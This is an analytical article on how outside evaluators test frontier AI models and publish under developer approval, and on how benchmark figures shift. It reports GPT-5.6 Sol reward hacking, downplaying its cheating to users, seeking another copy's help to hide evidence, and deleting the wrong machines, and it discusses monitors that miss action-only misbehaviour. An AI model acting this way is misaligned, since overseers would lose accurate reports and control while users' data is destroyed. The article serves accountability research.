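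METR published such critical reviews that they are good evidence Anthropic wasn't using its veto to suppress criticism in these cases. Anthropic had also allowed METR to say publicly that it was conducting the reviews, so people might have noticed if one had never appeared. But a veto can affect a review even if it's never used, because an evaluator that wants access to the next report has a reason to soften its criticism, and readers can't see what it left out. METR said in both 2026 reviews that it wanted to limit Anthropic's control to redactions, but Anthropic still had a veto when Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes reviewed part of a later risk report for METR. OpenAI has also had a right to approve METR's text about one of its models.

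### The Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic called the 2025 review a pilot of a possible "future accountability process", and its safety framework did not require the report at the time. Anthropic's later *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version effective 8 July, describes outside review of risk reports as an aim and commits the company to it once its models reach the threshold for automated R&D. Anthropic will consider this threshold reached if a model could replace all of the company's researchers and research engineers at a competitive cost, or if automation appears to have doubled the pace of AI progress.

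But Anthropic makes that decision itself, and the decision is closely related to the judgement in the February report that METR found poorly supported. If Anthropic is too confident that its models cannot automate research, it will underrate the risk and will also be less likely to have to let an outsider check the rating.

The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees appoint members of Anthropic's board, could in principle solve this problem. Since 29 April 2026, two days after METR handed over its May reviews, the policy has allowed the Trust to request an external review of a risk report and to approve the reviewers Anthropic selects. Anthropic must also brief the trustees regularly. The Trust could therefore request a review when Anthropic's assessment looks weak, without waiting for the company to declare a model dangerous enough to require one.

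The trustees had not used this power when Anthropic published its next risk report in August. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, thought they should request a review of the following report at the latest. The August report would have been a good first one to review, since Anthropic used it to raise one of its risk ratings and to disclose an internal model more capable than any it had released.

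## METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol and who controls what testers may publish

METR also tests new models itself, and in June 2026 one of its tests failed to produce a usable result. OpenAI had given METR early access to GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable of three models it was about to release. The model exploited the test so often that METR's estimate of its ability ranged from 11.3 hours to more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored those attempts. METR published the range on 26 June without endorsing any figure in it, in a post that OpenAI had the right to approve first.

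### Three estimates from the same data

According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*, METR gives a model more than 100 programming tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day, then calculates the task length at which the model would succeed half the time. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) notes that this "50% time horizon" is the time a person would need, not how long the model can keep running.

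METR says a model is cheating if it improves its score by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using a strategy the task disallows. GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes obtained information about hidden tests or the expected answer instead of solving the problem. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any public model it had tested with the same harness.

| How METR treated cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
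|---|---|---|
| As failure (its standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

The scoring rule matters this much because the model cheated on tasks that strongly affect the estimate. Suppose METR ran a 20-hour task ten times, and the model solved it honestly in three runs, failed in two and cheated in five. Its success rate would be 30% if METR counted cheating as failure, 80% if it counted cheating as success, and 60% if it discarded the runs with cheating. The task would be too long for the model under the first rule but not under the other two.

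Each rule for scoring the runs in which the model cheated has a problem. Counting them as failures may underestimate the model, because it might have been able to solve the tasks honestly. Counting them as successes gives it credit for work it didn't do. Discarding them left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks. The upper end of the resulting interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work.

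METR concluded that it did "not consider any of these numbers to represent a robust measurement". It could have followed its standard method and reported only 11.3 hours. Seven months earlier, METR had given a single estimate for another OpenAI model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, of 2 hours 42 minutes, with a range of 75 to 350 minutes. Reporting 11.3 hours would have been just as specific, and another tester with the same access could have tried to refute it. But even if the figure was correct, readers would have learned little from it about what GPT-5.6 Sol could do.

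METR still reached a conclusion about the risk. It did not believe that GPT-5.6 Sol could fully automate AI research, or that it met the "Critical" threshold for self-improvement, the highest level in OpenAI's safety framework. METR based this on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities, which suggested that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. This evidence is much weaker than a successful test would have been, because the scores came from the developer and the trend shows only what to expect from a typical new model, not whether this model is typical, which testing is meant to establish.

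### How OpenAI described the same behaviour

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), dated 9 July, has a one-paragraph summary of METR's test and a link to the original. OpenAI gets the main point right, reporting that METR found an unusually high rate of cheating and did not consider the result robust. But the summary leaves out all three estimates, so a reader who doesn't follow the link can't tell whether they ranged from 10 to 14 hours or from 11 to 270.

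OpenAI also makes a stronger claim than METR does. It says in the card that GPT-5.6 Sol's self-improvement capability is below "High," the level under Critical, while METR said only that the model was below Critical. OpenAI doesn't attribute the stronger claim to METR, but it summarizes METR's test in the section supporting that claim, so a hurried reader could assume that METR agreed. OpenAI's evidence comes from its own tests. In one, it gave its models 41 real bugs that had taken its researchers hours or days to fix, and the models solved only some of the difficult ones.

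METR and OpenAI also explain the cheating differently. METR calls it an undesirable propensity and says that its own prompts and task wording can affect how often a model cheats. OpenAI suggests that it may reflect better instruction following and training intended to make the model more persistent. Persistence is a plausible cause, but better instruction following is a strange explanation for using strategies that the task disallows.

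OpenAI found similar behaviour in its own employees' coding work. It took past conversations, had GPT-5.6 Sol and its predecessor GPT-5.5 each write a new final turn, and used a monitor to grade the severity of the results from 0 to 4. GPT-5.6 Sol reached level 3 more often than GPT-5.5. OpenAI defines this level as behaviour that a reasonable user would probably not anticipate and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking. In one example from internal use, a user authorised the model to delete three virtual machines. It couldn't find them, so it ran a destructive clean-up on three others.

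OpenAI says the absolute rate "remains low". Transformer took the figure of 0.00251, or about one in 400, from a chart in the card. Whether that is low depends on how much damage each case does and how often people use the model. OpenAI graded only one turn per conversation, so a job with many turns could go wrong more often. Outsiders can dispute whether the rate is low, but they can't check it without the employees' conversations.

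OpenAI's card also summarises hacking tests by the UK AI Security Institute, in which GPT-5.6 Sol attempted to cheat in 12% of samples, slightly less than GPT-5.5 at 15%. The record rate that METR saw may therefore depend partly on METR's tasks and prompts.

### Apollo's results and METR's reassurance

OpenAI reports that Apollo Research, which tests models for deception and sabotage, found no evidence that GPT-5.6 Sol posed a substantially higher risk of catastrophic scheming than earlier models. Apollo also found that the model wrote about being in an alignment test in 16% of samples, compared with 43% for a version of GPT-5.5. OpenAI warns that the lower rate may mean either that the model noticed the tests less often or that it noticed them without writing it down.

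METR, however, reported "substantial situational awareness" and reasoning about the test environment. OpenAI's measure, which covers any reasoning about how the model will be graded, rewarded or monitored, was slightly higher for GPT-5.6 Sol than for GPT-5.5. Each organisation used different tasks and counted different things, so these results are not necessarily contradictory. In one of Apollo's tests, the model was completely wrong about the purpose of the test in about 70% of samples, so a model can evidently think a lot about being tested without working out what the test is for.

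The reports are harder to reconcile on how reassuring the cheating is. METR considered it "a reassuring sign" that the model misbehaved fairly openly and that OpenAI noticed and reported it. METR reasoned that if OpenAI could catch this, it would probably also catch something worse, such as a model that systematically sought power. METR said it might become more worried if future models misbehaved much less, because they could have learned to avoid detection.

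This argument is coherent because it is about OpenAI's monitoring, not whether the model is good. But if frequent cheating is reassuring and its absence may be alarming, it is hard to say what result would count against the monitoring. Catching clumsy misbehaviour is also weak evidence that a company would catch the subtle kind. Transformer made a similar objection, pointing to Apollo's finding that the model rarely mentioned being tested.

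Some of the misbehaviour was less open. METR wrote that the incidents OpenAI had shared included attempts to get another copy of the model to conceal evidence. None of the three examples in OpenAI's card is of this kind. The UK institute found that GPT-5.6 Sol often played down its cheating, or left it out, when summarising its work for the user, even though it called the same behaviour cheating in its private reasoning. Monitors that could read this reasoning remained effective, which supports METR's view, but monitors that saw only the model's actions were much less reliable.

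METR acknowledged that a normal test before release cannot settle whether models are learning to evade a company's monitors. Checking this would require deep access to the company's internal systems, which only the company can grant.

### OpenAI's right to approve METR's post

OpenAI gave METR access that ordinary users don't get. METR could read the model's raw chain of thought, test a "railfree" version (apparently one without the usual safety restrictions) and see OpenAI's answers to a questionnaire about risk. In return, METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the post before publication.

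METR says in a footnote that it had much the same informal understanding with OpenAI as with Anthropic in 2025. The company would review the post to check for confidential information and intellectual property, not to approve its conclusions about safety. METR says the review led to no changes in its conclusions, takeaways or tone. It considers such reviews reasonable because developers will share more technical details if they know that these won't become public by accident.

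But METR also warned that OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that relied on non-public information. For that reason, it wrote, the evaluation "shouldn't be interpreted as robust formal oversight or accountability". It is a good sign that OpenAI approved the post with this warning in it, and that Anthropic didn't block METR's criticism.

The legal right still matters. METR's verdict on automated research relied partly on scores that OpenAI had shared, so OpenAI could probably have blocked its publication. METR was free to publish anything that depended only on public information, and it could have repeated its tests once the model was on sale. But a warning is most useful before a release, when the least information is public and the developer has the most power to block the warning.

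METR had tested GPT-5 under similar terms in August 2025. Sato, a member of METR's technical staff, later listed what was missing from the public report: details of a checklist of assurances from OpenAI, some longer extracts of the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report that METR had given OpenAI on 1 August. Sato said that none of these redactions affected METR's conclusions or tone. The list lets readers at least judge whether the missing material sounds important. METR's November 2025 report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max carried the same notice about OpenAI's review and approval.

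OpenAI had somewhat more influence over METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, published in August 2026, about OpenAI agents that had broken into Hugging Face. OpenAI could redact any non-public information, and METR also edited the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone after feedback from the company. METR stood by its conclusions, but disclosed that worry about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents had influenced its decisions during drafting, editing and redaction.

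That report improved on a simple right of approval in one way, by giving readers some idea of what was missing. METR and OpenAI tried to agree on wording to describe each redaction, and METR stated at the top whether OpenAI had removed anything else important to the report's conclusions.

### What an evaluator has to lose

METR runs on donations, takes no funding from OpenAI or other AI companies, and can't accept donations from employees of frontier developers. It uses a lot of free computing credits from the companies, including about $400,000 worth for the Hugging Face investigation. Its dependence on them for access to the next model is more serious and gives METR a reason to soften its criticism, as with Anthropic's risk reports.

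METR described some of this caution in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), an assessment that involved several companies. METR says it tried not to invite obvious comparisons between them on capabilities or safety. A customer or regulator choosing between two developers would want that comparison. METR recommended that future assessments have clearer standards for what companies must disclose to the assessor and to the public.

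METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) says that only the researchers directly involved know about a non-public model, and that they refer to it by a codename. This secrecy makes leaks less likely, but it also leaves fewer colleagues to look for mistakes before publication.

METR can avoid these restrictions by testing models without the developer's help. In *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control*, METR labels its evaluations of the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen "no company involvement". Anyone can download those models, so no developer had to approve the results. But without OpenAI's help, METR could not have tested GPT-5.6 Sol before its release or learned about OpenAI's internal incidents.

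A simple improvement would be to put the informal understanding into the contract. The contract could let OpenAI remove trade secrets and dangerous details within a fixed time, and guarantee METR the right to publish its conclusions and to say that something is missing. If OpenAI only meant to check for confidential information, it would give up very little. METR might reply that formal terms would deter some companies, and it praised the June arrangement for avoiding the "friction" of formal oversight. That is a fair argument for a pilot, but it is weaker here because METR has been testing models in partnership with OpenAI since 2023.

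### The dismissal of three OpenAI safety researchers

An evaluator also needs the developer's employees to answer its questions. News emerged in October 2026 that OpenAI had fired three safety staff: Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been METR's technical contact during the Hugging Face investigation. According to Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, Korbak wrote that talking to METR was his job, and said OpenAI had told him verbally, but not in writing, that it fired him because of the way he had communicated with METR.

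OpenAI disputes the researchers' account. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Associated Press, published by ABC News, 2026) quotes the company as saying the dismissals were for a "breach of trust" and "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. It did not publicly connect the dismissals with METR.

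The other two described their cases differently. Wang said OpenAI's stated reason for firing her was that she had accessed an executive's email. She said the company had given her this access for recruiting, and that IT had not removed it when she asked. Balesni believes OpenAI fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests. In a joint letter, the researchers wrote that Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details from materials before sharing them.

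Outsiders can't tell who is right, because OpenAI has not published the specific violations and Korbak's account is of a private conversation. The two versions of his dismissal may be compatible. An employee could break a confidentiality policy while talking to METR, and the company could call this mishandling information while the employee calls it doing his job. OpenAI and Korbak would then disagree about how much he was allowed to tell METR.

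Whatever the reason, the dismissals could make OpenAI's staff more cautious with outside testers. METR's nondisclosure agreement protects the company's secrets, but it doesn't protect employees whom the company later accuses of sharing too much. A nervous employee could answer every question truthfully but not volunteer a fact that would change the evaluator's conclusions. OpenAI could reduce this risk by giving its staff written rules on what they may share with METR.

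The three researchers also feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to justify ending its work with METR or giving outside auditors much less access. That had not happened by 22 October, when METR announced the results of another project at OpenAI. One employee each from METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents and found several new weaknesses.

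## The disputed and changing benchmark figures for GPT-6 Astra

In September 2026 OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra with a reported score of 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a test in which models play unfamiliar games, and listed its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at 7.8%. Both scores were genuine, but the two models had used different harnesses. With the standard harness that Sol had used, Astra scored 62.7%. Within about a day of publishing the launch post, OpenAI also changed at least eight other benchmark figures in it, then changed several of them back. The post has no record of these edits, but outsiders could trace them through copies of the page saved by a web archive.

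### OpenAI's challenge to a score of 7.8%

The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, gives a model simple two-dimensional games without instructions, so the model has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. Its score depends on how many actions it needs compared with people, who can solve all the games. Sol's official score in July was 7.8%, and an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.5, scored 0.4%.

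OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (29 July 2026) blamed ARC Prize's harness for much of this. A game can take hundreds of moves. For each one, the model reasons privately, chooses an action and can leave a brief note. The harness threw away the private reasoning after every action, so Sol had to work out the game again from its past moves and notes. Once that record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part.

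OpenAI changed two settings. It kept the model's private reasoning from one request to the next, and it summarized the oldest material instead of deleting it, a method OpenAI calls compaction. ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI's coding product, already work this way. On the test's public games, Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as much text.

The 38.3% can't simply replace the 7.8%, because ARC Prize bases official scores on a different, unpublished set of games. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compared the 38.3% with the official 30.2% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, the record at the time. But with the original harness, Sol had scored higher on the public games (13.3%) than on the unpublished ones (7.8%). If its new score dropped by the same proportion, it would be about 22%, well below Opus 5's. But according to ARC Prize's testing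 policy, the public games are harder, which would make 38.3% an underestimate. Only a run on the unpublished games could have settled which model was ahead.

ARC Prize replied that it tests every model without company-specific settings so that comparisons are fair. François Chollet, one of its founders, then said that general settings available to any paying developer are acceptable, but a harness built for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format is not. He conceded that different settings for different companies create "a potential parity issue", but considered this tolerable if testers clearly report the settings and the cost.

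The standard harness may not have been neutral either. According to The Decoder, people disagreed about whether ARC Prize had used an older type of interface that lacked features Anthropic's interface already offered. If it had, OpenAI's model would have been at a disadvantage even though every model used the same harness.

### What the two harnesses measure

Five weeks after OpenAI's challenge, ARC Prize tested Astra with two harnesses. The Standard harness carries forward only the notes the model writes. The Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's private reasoning and uses compaction, much as OpenAI had done in July. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the scores at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model reasons before it acts.

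| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The Standard score measures how well a model does when it has the same minimal interface as every other model and must choose what to write down. This makes it better for comparing models from different companies. The Provider Adapter score measures what Astra can do with the memory features OpenAI designed for it, which is more useful to customers who would have those features turned on. The 99.9% run cost $18,817 and the 62.7% run cost $26,098, so higher spending doesn't explain the higher score.

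Outsiders can inspect the Standard runs more easily because the notes are readable. ARC Prize could quote the shorthand Astra invented to track objects and plans. With the Provider Adapter, nobody outside OpenAI can read the reasoning the model carries forward. Outsiders can still repeat the test on the public games with either setup, using ARC Prize's published code.

ARC Prize's policy is to run each test once, so the scores have no measure of uncertainty. With the Standard harness, Astra scored twice as high with no reasoning as with low reasoning. This may be because a model that can't reason privately puts more of its thinking into the notes, which the harness keeps, or because single runs vary a lot. The small differences within the right-hand column could also be due to chance, but the difference between the harnesses almost certainly isn't, because the Provider Adapter scored at least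 35 points higher at every reasoning level.

The policy also limits each run on the semi-private games to $10,000, but all of Astra's listed runs cost at least $17,000. Either ARC Prize made an exception or its policy was out of date, so a tester's own documents need checking too.

### Astra's 99.9% next to Sol's 7.8%

OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists Astra's 99.9% and Sol's 7.8% in the same row of a table. In a footnote, OpenAI explains that it tested Astra with its own harness, "which changes two settings to better match real-world performance", but doesn't mention that Sol's score came from a different harness. The table also leaves out the 62.7%. OpenAI must have known about the problem, because it had argued in July that 7.8% understated Sol's ability because of the harness. It still used that score as the baseline for its new model.

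The two published scores are 92 percentage points apart. With the Standard harness for both models, the gap is 55 points, so about 37 points of the apparent improvement came from the change of harness. Using the Provider Adapter for both would be just as fair, but ARC Prize's *Results* lists no such score for GPT-5.6, only the 7.78%. The nearest substitute is the 38.3% that OpenAI measured on the public games, which would leave a gap of roughly 62 points. Astra was far better than Sol by any of these measures, so the misleading and unfair comparison was also unnecessary.

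TNW's headline, *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, therefore overstates the harness's role, since more of the gap came from the model. But the article reports that Claude Opus 5 cleared every level with a harness built by Nvidia, up from 30.2%, so a harness can make much more difference than OpenAI's two settings made for Sol.

According to TNW, the comparison of 99.9% with 7.8% spread widely, including in the site's own launch coverage. The programmer Willison (2026) pointed out both harness scores in *GPT‑6 Astra* on launch day, which took no special access because ARC Prize had already published them. Without an independent tester, readers would have had only OpenAI's footnote, which doesn't show how much the harness affected the score.

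OpenAI also quoted Greg Kamradt, the president of ARC Prize, as saying that Astra had surpassed the human baseline for efficiency on 96% of levels. The baseline for each level was the median number of actions taken by people who completed it. The 96% result also came from the Provider Adapter. With its full memory features, Astra may well have matched people, but nothing in the quotation indicates that the result depended on those features.

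ARC Prize has promised to report both kinds of score and label them clearly, but the text of its results table lists GPT-5.6's 7.78% and GPT-6's 99.95% in a single column without naming either harness. Later models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic are also listed with scores above 96%, and readers can't tell from the numbers alone which of these are comparable with the 7.78%. OpenAI's challenge in July led to a better testing policy, but readers can still easily make the old comparison.

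### Eight figures that moved

The launch post was also changing. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, compared archived copies of it for Fortune. OpenAI put the post online shortly after 2 p.m. Eastern time on 3 September, withdrew it, and put it back later that afternoon. Speaking to Fortune, the company first blamed a bug in its publishing system, then an internet outage, and finally said it couldn't disclose the reason, but that it had nothing to do with the benchmark figures.

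The archive saved its first copy at 2:23 p.m. The hallucination rates were the same in the fifth copy, saved at 3:11 p.m., but had changed by the sixth, saved at 5:20 p.m. The table below combines Forlini's findings with the figures in a later copy of OpenAI's post.

| Figure | First copy | After the first edit | Evening of 4 September | Later copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Astra, hallucination rate (lower is better) | 4.2% | 2% | 4.2% | 4.2% |
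| GPT-5.6 Sol, hallucination rate | 12.2% | 9.4% | 12.2% | 12.2% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, FrontierMath | 87.8% | 78% | 83% | 87.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, FrontierMath | 83% | 80.5% | 83% | 83% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, recent ExploitBench | 5.5% | 11.5% | 11.5% | 5.5% |
| Astra, coding | 57.7% | 57.9% | 57.9% | 57.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, HealthBench Professional | 56.6% | 58.1% | 58.1% | 58.1% |
| Claude Opus 5, HealthBench Professional | 54.5% | 56.4% | 56.4% | 56.4% |

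FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems, and OpenAI used the hardest tier. The "recent ExploitBench" is OpenAI's own test of whether models can exploit software vulnerabilities from the previous three months. HealthBench Professional tests how well a model helps clinicians.

TNW concluded that the pattern "runs mostly one way", in Astra's favour. The table only partly supports this. Of the first eight edits, four made Astra look better, either directly or by lowering another model's score, and four improved the scores of Sol or Anthropic's models. The most eye-catching edits did favour Astra, halving its reported hallucination rate and widening its lead over Fable 5.1 in mathematics from about 10 points to 20.

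But OpenAI didn't keep those gains. The only first-round changes that lasted were 0.2 points for Astra in coding and between one and two points for each of the two Anthropic models on HealthBench Professional. There may also have been another change in Anthropic's favour. One English copy of the post lists a FrontierMath score of 87.8% for an older model, Claude Fable 5, while OpenAI's Chinese and Lithuanian versions list 90.2%.

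The temporary figures still mattered because they were online on the evening of the launch, when many journalists and customers would have first read the post. Someone who copied down a hallucination rate of 2% that evening could not have learned from the post that OpenAI had gone back to 4.2%.

### Were the changes noise, corrections or a search for better scores?

OpenAI told Fortune that most evaluations have "noise within a few percentage points", depending on the model version, harness and run. It said it had made fixes so that the numbers would be its best estimate of how the available models perform. Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at the data company Snorkel AI, wasn't surprised by the updates, because companies are often still changing the model, its settings and the grading in the last days before a launch.

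This explanation is good for differences between a draft and the published post, but less convincing for figures that changed after publication and then returned to exactly their old values. A third run would probably have produced a slightly different hallucination rate, so OpenAI most likely restored the original numbers. Both models' rates had also fallen at the same time. That could be a coincidence, but a change that affected both tests, such as different grading or a different level of effort, seems more likely.

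"A few percentage points" is also a lot of noise for a rate of 4.2%. If the true rate could easily be 2% or 6%, OpenAI shouldn't have reported it to a tenth of a point without an error range. Noise of that size wouldn't explain Fable 5.1's drop of almost ten points.

Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, two researchers at Stanford, suggested a less innocent explanation, "benchmaxxing", in which a company reruns a test under different conditions until it gets a better score. They told Forlini that this can be done very quickly and helps with marketing. They had no direct evidence that OpenAI had done it. The restored figures are evidence against this explanation, and so is the fact that OpenAI published results on which Astra trailed Anthropic's models. On Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, Astra scored 57.2% and Fable 5.1 scored 65.0%.

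OpenAI discloses in its post that scores are "the maximum at any effort", which probably explains another change. A draft that OpenAI gave journalists before the launch listed Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score as 98.6%, exactly what ARC Prize measured at maximum effort with the Provider Adapter. The published 99.9% matches the run at high effort. OpenAI seems to have replaced one valid result with a slightly better one. Readers can work this out only because ARC Prize published all six runs.

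Choosing the best of several runs raises a score even if the model hasn't improved. If scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 2 points, the best of five will be about 2.3 points above the model's average. Readers therefore need to know how many runs a company did to judge a small lead.

### The missing number of test items

Reuel and Hardy complained more specifically about the system card, where they expected to find the technical details behind the launch figures. For the internal hallucination benchmark, they found "barely any details about the evaluation", and the card did not even give the number of test items.

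Readers would need to know how many items the benchmark has to judge whether chance could explain the edit. If it had 200 items, the change from 4.2% to 2% would mean about eight errors in one run and four in another, a difference that chance could easily produce. If it had 5,000 items, the errors would fall from 210 to 100, which chance could not plausibly explain, so something about the test or the model would have to be different.

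The FrontierMath scores show how much a reader can learn from the size of a test. OpenAI's post doesn't state the number of problems, but the published percentages closely fit a set of 41. On that assumption, Fable 5.1's scores of 87.8%, 78% and 83% correspond to 36, 32 and 34 correct answers. A difference of four problems sounds much less dramatic than ten percentage points, and might occur between two runs of the same model. But OpenAI usually takes rivals' scores from published leaderboards, according to Forlini. If it did so here, noise in its own testing can't explain the change, and it must have switched to a different published result. (It did run the Claude models itself on HealthBench Professional, according to a footnote.)

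It isn't clear what the hallucination benchmark measures. The section on hallucinations in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test on ChatGPT conversations in which users had reported factual errors, and it also doesn't give the number of conversations. But OpenAI put the 4.2% in the alignment table of the launch post, where the accompanying text is about models' misleading claims about their own capabilities. A customer might take the 4.2% to be the rate of false statements in ordinary answers, which neither description supports. TNW reports that Astra's hallucination rate was 51% and Sol's was 92% on a knowledge test by the company Artificial Analysis. Those results also suggest that Astra hallucinates less than Sol, but the rates are so different from OpenAI's that "hallucination rate" means little without a description of the test.

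### What the post and the system card record

Copies of the edited launch post contain no dated correction note. The closest thing to one is a footnote about Sol's score on the recent ExploitBench, which OpenAI had raised from 5.5% to 11.5% and then lowered again. The footnote gives both scores but omits that the post had briefly listed the higher one.

OpenAI also explains the scores differently in the footnote than it did to Fortune. It had told Fortune that it might go back to 5.5% because the 11.5% came from a reasoning level that customers couldn't buy, which implies that 5.5% is the fairer score. In the footnote, OpenAI attributes the 5.5% to a limit of 300 turns per attempt, which customers wouldn't face, and says that Sol reached 11.5% "at similar settings" when it ran into fewer limits. This implies that 5.5% is too low. Both explanations could be true if the two runs differed in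 more than one way, but readers have to guess which score better describes the model on sale.

This footnote gives the size of the test, 20 vulnerabilities. A score of 5.5% would be 1.1 vulnerabilities, so OpenAI must have averaged several attempts or awarded partial credit, but the footnote doesn't specify which.

The system card, by contrast, has a dated changelog, as some of Anthropic's cards do, with entries for 9, 22 and 29 September. On 22 September OpenAI recorded that it had corrected Astra's HealthBench results because of a misconfiguration. But the log doesn't give the old values or describe the misconfiguration, so readers can't tell how large the error was or whether the same problem might have affected other tests. The card now lists a score of 64.7% for Astra on HealthBench Professional, while copies of the launch post list 63.4%, which may be the uncorrected score.

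OpenAI evidently has a way to record changes to a document about Astra, but it didn't use it for the launch post, the document most customers were likely to read. A launch post is closer to advertising than a system card is, but news coverage repeated this one's figures, and customers would reasonably expect them to stay the same or to carry a note if they changed.

### What archived copies can prove

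An archived copy is good evidence of what a page contained at a particular time, because the developer doesn't control the archive. Without the copies, OpenAI could have denied or forgotten the edits, and a reader who remembered a hallucination rate of 2% would have had trouble proving that the page once listed it.

Archives save pages at irregular intervals. No copy of Astra's post was saved between 3:11 p.m. and some time after 5 p.m., and OpenAI could have changed a figure more than once in that gap. The saved copies don't show why a figure changed. They also don't include drafts, and Fortune knew about the 98.6% only because OpenAI had sent it an advance copy. Astra's launch also drew more attention than most. The archive had at least six copies of the post within about three hours, while a small company's model card might go unsaved for months.

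People can also misread the copies. Forlini reported that Fable 5.1's FrontierMath score was listed as 83% on 4 September, but a later copy shows the original 87.8%. OpenAI may have edited the figure a third time, or Forlini may have taken the number from Sol's column, which showed 83% that day. OpenAI could settle the question with a short statement.

### What a version record would have needed

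Chen told Forlini that companies should report what has changed about an assessment when they revise its results. For Astra's launch post, this would have meant keeping the old figure visible next to the new one, with the time of the change. Each entry would also have needed the model version, effort level, harness, and number of test items and runs for both results. For a rival's score, OpenAI would have had to name the leaderboard it came from or state that it had run the test itself.

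The most important part would have been the reason for the edit. Correcting a mistake, choosing a better run and changing the test conditions can all produce the same edit, but they have different consequences. If the 2% hallucination rate was a mistake, readers should ignore it. If it was a valid result at another level of effort, customers can learn from it that they could halve the rate by changing a setting. If OpenAI got both rates under identical conditions, readers should not treat either as precise.

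An outsider can write nearly all of the entry for the change in the ARC-AGI-3 score: OpenAI replaced 98.6%, from one run at maximum effort, with 99.9%, from one run at high effort. Both runs used the Provider Adapter, and the Standard harness gave at most 62.7%. For the hallucination rate, an outsider can fill in only the old and new figures and the approximate times.

OpenAI could keep a log of score changes on a separate page and group the small ones together, so that trivial entries, such as the 0.2-point change in coding, don't fill up a launch post with dozens of scores. Writing the log should take little extra work, because the teams that calculate the scores already report them to a central team for publication, and somebody there presumably knew why the hallucination rate had changed before editing the page.

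## How Anthropic records corrections to its system cards and risk reports

Several of Anthropic's system cards have a changelog on the second page, which is the kind of log that OpenAI's launch post for Astra lacked. It dates each edit and usually includes a line or two on what changed. The entries range from a semicolon to a mistake about a model's training data, and Anthropic lists them by date, so readers have to work out which ones matter. In August 2026, Anthropic decided that it had rated a risk too low in February. It explained this correction, its most serious, deep inside a new risk report rather than in a changelog.

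### Edits that look trivial

On 16 July 2025, Anthropic recorded in the system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 that it had "changed a semicolon to a comma". Recording such a trivial change suggests that the company is not hiding larger ones. But Anthropic gave it only as an example of several "minor formatting errors", so readers still have to trust its judgement of what is minor.

That judgement can be wrong. In its log for Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic described the change from "Claude Opus 4's ability" to "Claude Opus 4.5's ability" as fixing a typo. The phrase came from the section on a staff survey, which Anthropic had used as evidence that Opus 4.5 could not replace an entry-level researcher. The error was probably a slip, but it named the wrong model in the evidence for a safety decision.

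The changelog of the Claude Opus 4.8 card is one line long. On 3 June 2026, six days after publishing the card, Anthropic replaced "a 1M token limit" with "an unlimited token budget" in a section on tests where several AI agents work together. (A token is a short piece of text, often part of a word.) Anthropic changed no scores, but the correction matters more to a challenger than a change of a tenth of a point in a result, because anyone who had repeated the test with a limit of a million tokens might have got a lower score and concluded that Anthropic's was inflated.

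### Corrected scores

On 2 September 2025 Anthropic "fixed incorrect evaluation numbers" in the Claude 4 card for a test called Claude Code Impossible Tasks. The test measures how often a model cheats on programming tasks that have no honest solution, so the wrong numbers were about safety, not just skill. Anthropic said it had already published the correct numbers on 5 August, in an addendum about Claude Opus 4.1, so the two documents gave different numbers for the same test for four weeks.

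Anthropic was honest in mentioning the delay. However, the entry only refers to a footnote and gives neither the old figures nor the new ones. Someone who had quoted the old figures could not tell from the log how large the error was, or whether it had made the models look better or worse.

Anthropic explained its corrections much better in the card for Claude Opus 4.6. Several involved BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web. Some answers had counted as correct although the model reached them in ways the test did not intend. On 6 March 2026, after improving its software for detecting this, Anthropic lowered the score for a single agent from 83.97% to 83.73% and the score for a team of agents from 86.81% to 86.57%. Each score fell by 0.24 percentage points, or three of the test's 1,266 questions.

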